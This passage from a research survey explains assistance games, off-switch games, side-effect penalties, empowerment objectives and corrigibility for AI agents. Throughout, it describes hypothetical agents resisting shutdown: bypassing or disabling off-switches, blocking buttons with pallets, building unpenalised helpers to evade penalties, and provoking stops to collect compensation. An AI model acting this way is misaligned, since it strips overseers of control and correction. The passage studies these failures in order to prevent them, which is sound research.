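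In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with no idea of θ would infer from this that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither teaching nor learning needs a separate reward.

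Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a single decision-maker could plan for both players by treating θ as a hidden part of the situation. The robot then needs to track only the current situation and the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ. Planning with hidden information is still very hard, but it doesn't require text or instructions, so in principle an agent that started from random weights could play the game.

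### The off-switch game

An agent that is uncertain about its reward but cannot learn more about it behaves exactly as if its reward were the average of the possibilities, so uncertainty alone does not make it cautious. Uncertainty matters in an assistance game because the human's actions depend on θ, so the agent can learn about θ by watching, asking or waiting.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to shutdown. A robot considering an action can bypass the human and act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth zero.

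Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

A human who never errs would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting would be worth 10p. That is at least 20p − 10, and more whenever p is below 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the action's possible values, a robot with a perfectly rational human never gains by disabling its switch, and strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

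Now suppose the human wrongly blocks a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, with probability e. Waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

The robot prefers waiting to acting only while e is at most 1 − p. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8. Waiting is worth 8.5 with a human who errs 5% of the time, but only 7 with one who errs 20% of the time. (When p is below one half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and it waits while e is at most p.)

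Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same formula causes problems for an agent that keeps learning. If the supervisor errs 5% of the time, the warehouse robot defers until it is more than 95% sure of a decision. After some months in one building, it may be 97% sure of most of its decisions and stop deferring on them. This benefits the supervisor if the robot's confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from mistaken beliefs about the supervisor, the robot bypasses the switch when the supervisor most needs it.

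Designers cannot solve this by keeping the robot very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be useful. In the original game, the human's decision is also the only source of information about θ. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

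### When the agent knows something the human does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a robot with the same goal as a perfectly rational human may have reason to avoid shutdown.

In their example, an assistant has a piece of code that would delete some files for a user. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

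| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This averages +1 over all four cases. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to +7/4. In the best possible pair of policies, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time.

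Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can share its entire observation with the user, always deferring is optimal again. Partial communication is less reliable. In some games where the assistant's best policy is always to defer, letting it send one extra message makes it best to almost never defer. Giving the user more information can also make the assistant defer less.

This problem is more serious for an experience-trained agent than for a language model, which can at least try to describe what it has noticed. The warehouse robot may have learned regularities that people have no words for, and it could not convey them with a few warning lights. In Garber and colleagues' example, bypassing the user also benefits the user, but a supervisor watching a robot ignore its switch could not be sure of that.

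### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a small Minecraft world, 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain one point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

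The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed because most of an untrained assistant's guesses about the house are wrong, so the assistant mainly learned to do nothing. One variant rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but the researchers warn that it could be dangerous, since an assistant could get more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

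AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, which chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning, whereas the assistant knows neither what the person will do nor which house is the right one. Its network therefore has four outputs, which the search combines:

1. The policy suggests promising actions for the assistant.
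2. A second output predicts what the person will do, so that the search can work out the next situation.
3. A third gives the probability of each type of block at every location in the finished house. The search uses these probabilities to estimate the reward.
4. The fourth is a value function, as in AlphaZero.

The assistant trained with a simulated person, and the researchers then tested it on 1,000 attempts at houses it had not seen. The simulated person had limited time, so even when it worked alone, it left part of each house unfinished.

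| | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when it acted from its trained policy without searching, so the search was useful mostly for training the policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 people each build the same house five times. After a practice build, participants worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper and with a fine-tuned baseline, in random order. The baseline was a network trained first to predict a builder's actions and then to copy recordings of an expert helper, much as developers train a language model before reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the baseline's at 1.7 and the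 expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. An agent can therefore learn, without any language, to treat a correction as evidence about a goal. The Minecraft game has no off switch, so the study does not test whether such an assistant would accept shutdown. It also does not show that assistance games are better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the researchers left out partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge in isolation.

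### Where people enter

AssistanceZero depends on people much less than a language model does, but it still depends on them. For example, its list of possible goals came from a dataset of houses that people had built in Minecraft. The assistant could guess the shape of a roof from a few blocks because these houses resemble each other.

The other is the human model that played the person during training. Laidlaw and colleagues developed it from 18 recorded episodes by five people, who built alone in half of the episodes and with an experienced player's help in the rest. They compared eight models, including these four. The first two learned to build efficiently by reinforcement learning, with no data from people.

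| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

The models that assumed people act near-optimally predicted real people badly and built much faster than people do. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built more slowly than people do. piKL, which combines imitation with search, was nearly as accurate as pure imitation and built at close to human speed. It also produced the assistants that worked best with other human models, while the near-optimal models produced the worst.

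Eighteen episodes of human data were enough to make the assistant useful to strangers without pretraining on text, which is encouraging for experience-trained agents. But a developer who used no human data would have to use something like the near-optimal models, unless agents can learn to cooperate with people by training with varied artificial partners. Minecraft building is also a narrow activity. In a warehouse, for example, a developer could learn little from eighteen recordings of workers about how they behave in a fire.

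A language model could supply the missing breadth. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help all make the user worse off. The assistant predicts the user's replies by prompting a language model to play someone with a given intention. For realism, the researchers made this internal model different from the simulated user in the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar method for training chatbots, in which a second language model judges whether the user's task was completed. The same approach might provide simulated workers for the robot to train with. As with Motif's judge, the human prior would stay outside the robot's own network.

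Training also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The simulator computes every reward from the plan of the house, although the assistant never sees that plan. The assistant is therefore an ordinary trained policy, so goal misgeneralisation is still possible even though the game defines the right goal.

### What an assistant can provably learn

Two theoretical papers from 2026 are about how well any assistant could do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and begin with no shared language. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then observe the reward. They have to develop a code as they go, using actions that also affect the reward.

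The number of possible codes is enormous. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

They give efficient algorithms for both players that keep this shortfall small when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as √T if the players agree on a codebook at the start. Either way, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of the best possible total. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for many problems thought to have none.

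The assistant can achieve this without a human prior, but the guarantee assumes that the human follows a particular learning algorithm, which real people would not follow. The assistant must also observe the true reward after every round. In a warehouse, somebody would have to measure or report that reward, and the robot could then exploit errors in the measurement.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a person can reveal the goal with a single action. In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person may want shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

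Suppose the robot thinks shape A has a probability of 20%, and the person, who does want A, places a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone who wants A would always do this, and someone who wants B would do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

That is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes shape B. Placing a block on top would not have helped the person either, because that would already have ruled out shape A. The person therefore cannot correct this robot, however rationally they act.

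Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person has thought about how the robot will react. Someone who wanted B would have placed a block on top to avoid confusion, so a person who places one at the side must want A. The method finds the best policy for both players when every goal has its own signalling action and signalling doesn't make the person worse off. It also runs quickly, because computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

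Few real tasks meet those conditions. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so no single action could identify the one the person wants. The person could describe it in a few sentences, but only to an assistant with a language interface.

### When the human model or the list of goals is wrong

A robot that looks for hidden signals in a person's actions may find some that the person never sent. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatched pairs. In the first, the robot takes actions at face value, but the person is trying to teach. In the second, the robot expects teaching, but the person is just doing the task. The paper proves that the first pair does better in any game with a shared reward.

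In the block example, suppose the robot correctly believes that people want shape A 20% of the time. A robot that takes actions at face value always builds B, so it is right 80% of the time, even if the person tries to teach it. A robot that expects teaching is always right when the person teaches. But when people ignore the robot, it misreads half of those who want B, so it is right only 60% of the time.

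Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model of the person is accurate. This is a good answer for regular users, who would soon discover that a block at the side means A, but a weaker one for a worker who walks past the robot without knowing that it is drawing conclusions.

A list of possible goals that omits the true one is harder to repair. Suppose the warehouse robot considers only "ship urgent parcels first" and "ship fragile parcels first", and a supervisor starts pulling parcels off a shelf because it is about to collapse. If the first few happen to be fragile, the robot becomes increasingly sure of the second goal. As in the off-switch game, this false confidence also makes it less willing to wait for permission. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence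 and choose not to act if it saw behaviour that was very unlikely under every goal on its list. That would protect the supervisor only if pulling down the parcels were very unlikely under both goals.

### Whether people have a fixed reward function

In *The Specification Trap* (2026), Spizzirri objects to the assumption that a person has a hidden θ. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no single function can rank every outcome. An assistance game assumes that the person has a reward function and that the assistant is uncertain only about which one. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what someone ought to have, because the same recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding.

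One reply is to give the agent a richer description of preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models people who may have several utility functions at once, or who cannot tell two similar options apart. Asked to choose between two options, such a person can answer "both". Spizzirri answers that the agent must still do one thing. It then has to weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical. But most of what a warehouse robot does raises no conflict between deep values, so it could save its questions for the cases that do.

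Stuart Russell, a co-author of several of these papers, developed a version of assistance games that Spizzirri considers an improvement on inverse reinforcement learning because it leads an agent to accept correction. Spizzirri still objects that the set of possible reward functions stays fixed while the agent's work changes the world and what people value. Updating the agent regularly helps, but between updates it optimises an old description of their values. Spizzirri does not yet offer a tested alternative, and leaves open whether a system could keep revising the framework it uses to understand values.

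Mathematical results partly support this worry. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but their guarantees require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. People's preferences do respond to the assistants they use. Spizzirri gives the example of users who approve actions they would once have refused, because the assistant has cultivated their trust. An assistant that works with someone for years could make its task easier by changing what that person wants, which is one reason some researchers try to help people without inferring their goals.

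## Penalising side effects and preserving people's options

An agent can avoid some damage without knowing what anyone wants. For example, a smashed crate of glass is useless to almost everyone, whatever the warehouse supervisor's current priorities are. Impact measures build on this by penalising an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers developed them for reinforcement learning agents and tested them on agents that began with random weights.

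### Baseline, difference and weight

*Be Considerate* (2021) gives the general form of such a penalty:

reward − β × d(new state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures the difference from it, and the weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. In the crudest version, the baseline for the warehouse robot would be a snapshot of the building taken that morning, and the robot would be penalised for every object out of place. That would include the parcels it delivered. It would also receive the same penalty for moving a crate one metre as for wedging it into a corner where nobody can get it out.

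*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. A robot receives a small penalty for moving a crate if it can push the crate back, and a large one for wedging the crate where it can't. But the method computes reachability between all pairs of states, and a world with only a thousand states has a million pairs.

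### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the ordinary reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals and λ is the weight. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. (The 2019 version also divides the penalty by a scale factor.)

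Suppose the robot can shove its way through a stack of crates, which earns a reward of 1.0, or drive around them, which earns 0.8. Shoving changes its auxiliary values by 5 on average, and driving around changes them by 1. With λ = 0.1, shoving scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and driving around scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the robot drives around. It would shove if λ were below 0.05. If λ were above 0.8, even driving around would score below zero, and the robot would stay where it is.

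The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to reach one goal usually goes along with the ability to reach many others, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one after its designers correct the reward. In small grid worlds, they drew the auxiliary rewards for every state at random. They used 30 auxiliary goals by default, but five were enough.

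AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown. If engineers are about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal. Hiding would preserve its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply. AUP penalises hiding because it leaves the robot with more ability than doing nothing would. For the same reason, AUP penalises collecting keys or tools that the task doesn't need.

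### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a set of grid games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. Standard agents performed well but tended to cause large side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in these games. Agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The researchers measured side effects by the damage to green patterns, which never affected the reward.

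These games have billions of states, too many to assign a random reward to each. Instead, the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned for a million steps to predict how much of this reward it could obtain after each action, then trained on the task with the penalty. The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

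| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

So a goal that nobody chose for its meaning gave useful protection, although the amount varied a lot between tasks. The compression gave the goal some structure, so it was not completely arbitrary. A plain random formula on the screen worked well only on the last task. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made things worse, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the small grids. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving.

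### What designers still have to choose

AUP needs no text, instructions or demonstrations. It particularly suits an agent trained on its own experience, because such an agent usually learns value functions anyway. Turner and colleagues suggest reusing value functions from earlier training. For example, a robot that has learned to handle vases and to clean could later be penalised for anything that affects its ability to do either.

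The penalty can only count harms that show up in the state description. If the robot's observations contain nothing about noise, no auxiliary goal depends on noise, and the robot gets no penalty for deafening the workers. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't capture. Because the penalty only shapes what the agent learns, the agent can still do serious damage during learning.

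The right weight can change over time. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested this in a grid where an agent crosses cells that hold many animals in summer and few in winter. They adjusted the weight after every step:

λ ← λ + η(harm − α)

where harm is 1 if the last step hurt an animal and 0 if it did not, α is the tolerated rate of harm and η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, a harmful step raises the weight by 0.08 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.02. When both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the one with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for standard AUP. In one winter run of 70 steps, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the other visited 36 but did more harm.

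However, this repair requires somebody or something to recognise harm and report it, a requirement that AUP had avoided. Overman and Bayati also note that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes.

Recent tests of side effects in language models check whether an action was permitted instead of measuring its impact. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models email, calendar and ticket tasks and checked whether each action was within the user's request. On ambiguous requests, the violation rate was 38.8%. Permission is closer than impact to what a user cares about, but an agent has to understand the request to stay within it.

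### How the penalty can go wrong

A poor baseline can give the agent an incentive to behave strangely. Turner and colleagues tested three cases in small grids. In the first, the agent can disable its off-switch. In the second, it earns reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and may then put the vase back on the belt. In the third, it may stop a pallet from reaching the person meant to receive it.

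| | Leaves off-switch working | Leaves saved vase alone | Lets pallet arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, compared with doing nothing at this step | yes | yes | yes |
| Compared with the starting state | no | yes | no |
| Compared with never having acted | yes | no | yes |
| Penalty for losses only | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | no | no | yes |

An agent penalised for differences from the starting state blocks the pallet, because the pallet's arrival would be a change. An agent penalised for differences from a history in which it never acted puts the vase back after rescuing it, because the vase breaks in that history and the agent would keep being penalised while the vase stayed intact. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

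The agent in the first row had a perfect model of its small world and could simulate several steps ahead. A version that relied only on learned values disabled its off-switch. Suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 and being off is worth 0. But an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249 and the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1. AUP would therefore give much less protection when the agent lacks a good world model.

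Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for tasks that need constant action. If a driver does nothing in a moving car, it crashes, so an agent compared with that baseline is not penalised for crashing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that suits every task. Some settings have no such default action. In text-based adventure games, Overman and Bayati used the option that broke the fewest ethical rules as the default, and had a language model count the violations.

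Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had worked on low-impact AI, raised the further problem that an agent could avoid the AUP penalty by building a helper. The penalty measures only what the robot itself could achieve. The robot could build a second machine that has no penalty, which ships parcels by any means available and also restrains the first robot so that its abilities stay exactly as they would have been. The first robot incurs a small penalty while it builds the helper and almost none afterwards. Counting the helper's abilities as the robot's own would close this gap, but engineers would need a test for what counts as a helper, and a hired contractor or a copied program might not meet it. The SafeLife agents were far too simple to try anything like this, so their results are little evidence of how AUP would handle it.

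Even when the penalty works as intended, it can fail to protect people's options, because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, AUP preserves the agent's own future options. A robot that can climb over crates loses no options when it fills an aisle with them, even though the workers can no longer get through.

### Empowerment as a goal

A more direct approach rewards the agent for keeping people able to influence what happens to them. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much information someone's actions carry about later states. For a person who takes action a in state s and later ends up in state s⁺, it is the average of

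log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

The ratio compares how likely the later state is given the person's action with how likely it is without knowing the action. Suppose a worker at a junction is equally likely to take any of four aisles, each leading to a different place. Knowing the choice makes the destination four times as likely, so the worker has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot blocks two aisles, and choosing either one leaves the worker at the junction, empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If it blocks all four, the worker's choice doesn't affect where they end up, and empowerment is zero. The original definition of empowerment uses whichever behaviour gives the highest value, while effective empowerment uses the person's actual behaviour, which makes it easier to estimate.

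*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's effective empowerment, which is how much the person's actions influence later states. One network learns to predict later states from the current state and the actions of both the person and the assistant. A second network makes the same prediction without the person's action. The assistant's reward is the first network's log-probability for the state that follows, minus the second's. For example, a worker turns left and ends up at the loading door. If the first network gave that outcome 80% and the second gave it 40%, the reward is one bit. If both gave it 80%, the worker's choice didn't matter and the reward is zero.

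They also prove that if people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and every state is reachable, then over a long enough horizon, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward people achieve. Real goals are not spread evenly, so the guarantee applies less well to any particular worker than to the population the proof assumes.

In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, the assistant worked with a simulated cook that researchers had trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. The assistant was not pretrained on text or given a description of the game's goal. But it had to observe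 the cook's actions directly and learn by trial and error alongside it, and no real people took part.

Giving people more influence over the future also doesn't always benefit them. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so gives up many possible holidays. An assistant that maximised the family's options might obstruct that decision. The measure also does not distinguish useful control from dangerous control. If the robot stacked crates so precariously that every step a worker took brought down a different pile, the worker's actions would carry a great deal of information about the future.

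### Whose power

Most workplaces include people the assistant does not serve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grids. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had beside an assistant that acted at random. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on top of that goal.

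The highest and lowest figures both came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that tried to infer the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96% of grids, often by freezing a bystander who came near the user. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27%. The researchers suspect that this assistant gained little from freezing because its empowerment estimates assumed the bystander would move at random. That assumption was lucky, and other ways of computing empowerment might not make it.

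Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander gained in 52% of the 106 grids where they had previously lost out, with no significant change in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to offset another's loss.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a measure that limits such trades. They start from goals a person might have, without guessing which are real. If C is the discounted probability that the person attains a given goal when they try, that person's power is

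I = log₂ Σ C²

summed over the possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each deciding between two further outcomes, has four goals at 50%, and so log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring makes reliable control count for more than a gamble. The measure also uses a model of people's mistakes, so an agent gains nothing by overwhelming someone with options.

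The power of a group is then

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

summed over its members, where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, no gain for one worker can make up for taking another's last bit of choice. Gains for two workers can. To stop gains for a thousand workers from outweighing one person's last choice, designers would need ξ to be about 10, so setting this number amounts to a political decision.

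Heitzig and Potham derive how an agent that roughly maximises this measure would behave in simple cases. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks for one confirmation and then obeys. It usually lets people pause it, but in most cases it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also expect it to gain power by accident, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. Finally, they expect it to sometimes mislead people about each other when false beliefs would help those people coordinate.

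*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tested an earlier version in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the room. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside without being told where the person wanted to go. A lookup table was enough for this small grid, but a warehouse would need a learned world model and a model of how people act when they want different things. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing possible goals from what language models have learned, which would reintroduce a human prior.

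### Picking people out in the world model

All of these formulas take a list of people as given. Unlike a language model, the warehouse robot has only the concepts its experience made useful. Perhaps one of them covers tall things that move and block aisles, which would include forklifts. Myers and colleagues note that their single-person method can equally be read as empowering every outside agent. In that reading, another company's robot counts as much as a worker.

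Engineers could give the robot a separate recogniser trained on labelled images of people. If the robot is penalised for reducing people's power, a worker the recogniser misses goes unprotected. A robot that maximises people's power also has an incentive to look for the recogniser's errors, because a motorised dummy misidentified as a person may be far easier to empower than a real worker. Heitzig and Potham have their agent maximise power only roughly, partly to limit this kind of over-optimisation, and they leave open who counts as human.

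## Designs for accepting shutdown and correction

In the off-switch game, a robot accepts shutdown only while it is unsure, because the human may know something it does not. Other researchers have tried to make agents accept shutdown whatever their goal turns out to be. This approach would suit an agent trained on its own experience, because engineers can define a stop button or the length of a run far more easily than what people want.

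The broader property is corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, or helps them do so
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a stop button, when they break
- preserves their ability to correct it as it changes.

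### Why reward can favour staying on

The warehouse robot earns one point per parcel and nothing while it is off. Suppose a supervisor is walking over to press its off button, and the robot would ship 20 more parcels if it stayed on. Pushing a pallet in front of the button takes as long as shipping one parcel. Blocking the button therefore earns the robot 19 more points than leaving it alone, even though the reward function has no term for survival.

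Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that something similar holds for most reward functions, under these conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can tell which one it is in.
- The agent follows a policy that achieves the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and it could instead stay forever in at least two other states.

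By "most", Turner and colleagues mean most of the ways to reassign any given reward function's rewards among the states. For example, suppose the robot can end up switched off, at the charging dock or at the loading door, and these states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The best policy goes to the state worth 3 and stays there. That state is "off" in two of the six possible orders. With a thousand such states, including "off", it would be best to be off in only one order in a thousand.

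Engineers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than shuffle rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture but do not prove that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) stresses this difference between avoiding shutdown and disempowering people.

A trained network may also fall far short of the optimal policy. If the robot's simulator had no stop button, the robot was never rewarded for blocking one and may ignore the button in a real building. It is more likely to resist shutdown if it encountered the button in training, or if it plans with a world model that predicts what the button does. Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes.

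In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extend the argument to learned goals. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that produces the right behaviour in training. If one of these goals would lead the robot to shut itself down in a new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a place the robot could keep returning to produces a goal that favours staying on, provided the robot cares enough about the distant future. The altered goal fits the training equally well if neither state came up in training. Each additional place of this kind makes shutdown less likely.

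Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. This is a good objection when applied to language models, whose training covers theft, snakes and requests to stop. But the warehouse robot may never have experienced anything like a request to stop, and would then have little to generalise from.

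### Utility indifference

Utility indifference changes the reward so that the agent gains nothing by affecting whether someone presses the button. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a payment that makes up for what it loses. Let N be the reward it expects if nobody presses the button, S the reward it expects if somebody does, and p the probability of a press. The total is

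(1 − p) × N + p × [S + (N − S)] = N

so p no longer matters. Suppose the robot would ship 10 parcels if left alone, the supervisor has a 50% chance of stopping it before it ships any, and blocking the button costs one parcel. Without the payment, leaving the button alone is worth 5 and blocking it is worth 9. With the payment, leaving it alone is worth 10 and blocking it is still worth 9.

By the same calculation, the robot has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it means one fewer parcel, repairing it is worth 9 and ignoring it is worth 10. The robot also has no reason to put a button on any machine it builds.

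The payment can even make shutdown attractive. Suppose a conveyor jams on half of all days, cutting deliveries from 10 parcels to 2, so the robot averages 6. If it can provoke the supervisor into stopping it on exactly those days, the remaining days average 10, and the payment raises the stopped days to 10 as well. Engineers can prevent this by calculating the payment as if nobody could have pressed the button. But the robot then plans as if nobody ever will, and might lift a crate over an aisle without considering what happens if someone stops it halfway.

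The compensating reward also has to be accurate, which is hard when a learned value function estimates it. If the function estimates the value of 10 parcels as 7, leaving the button alone is worth 8.5, and blocking it is again the better choice.

According to *Outdated*, a notebook on interruptible learning, Soares and colleagues treated shutdown buttons as toy models and concluded that their own approaches were insufficient. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later described a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect its key parts. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of simulated worlds without hostile forces, but warns that strong enough attackers could break it.

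### Safe interruptibility

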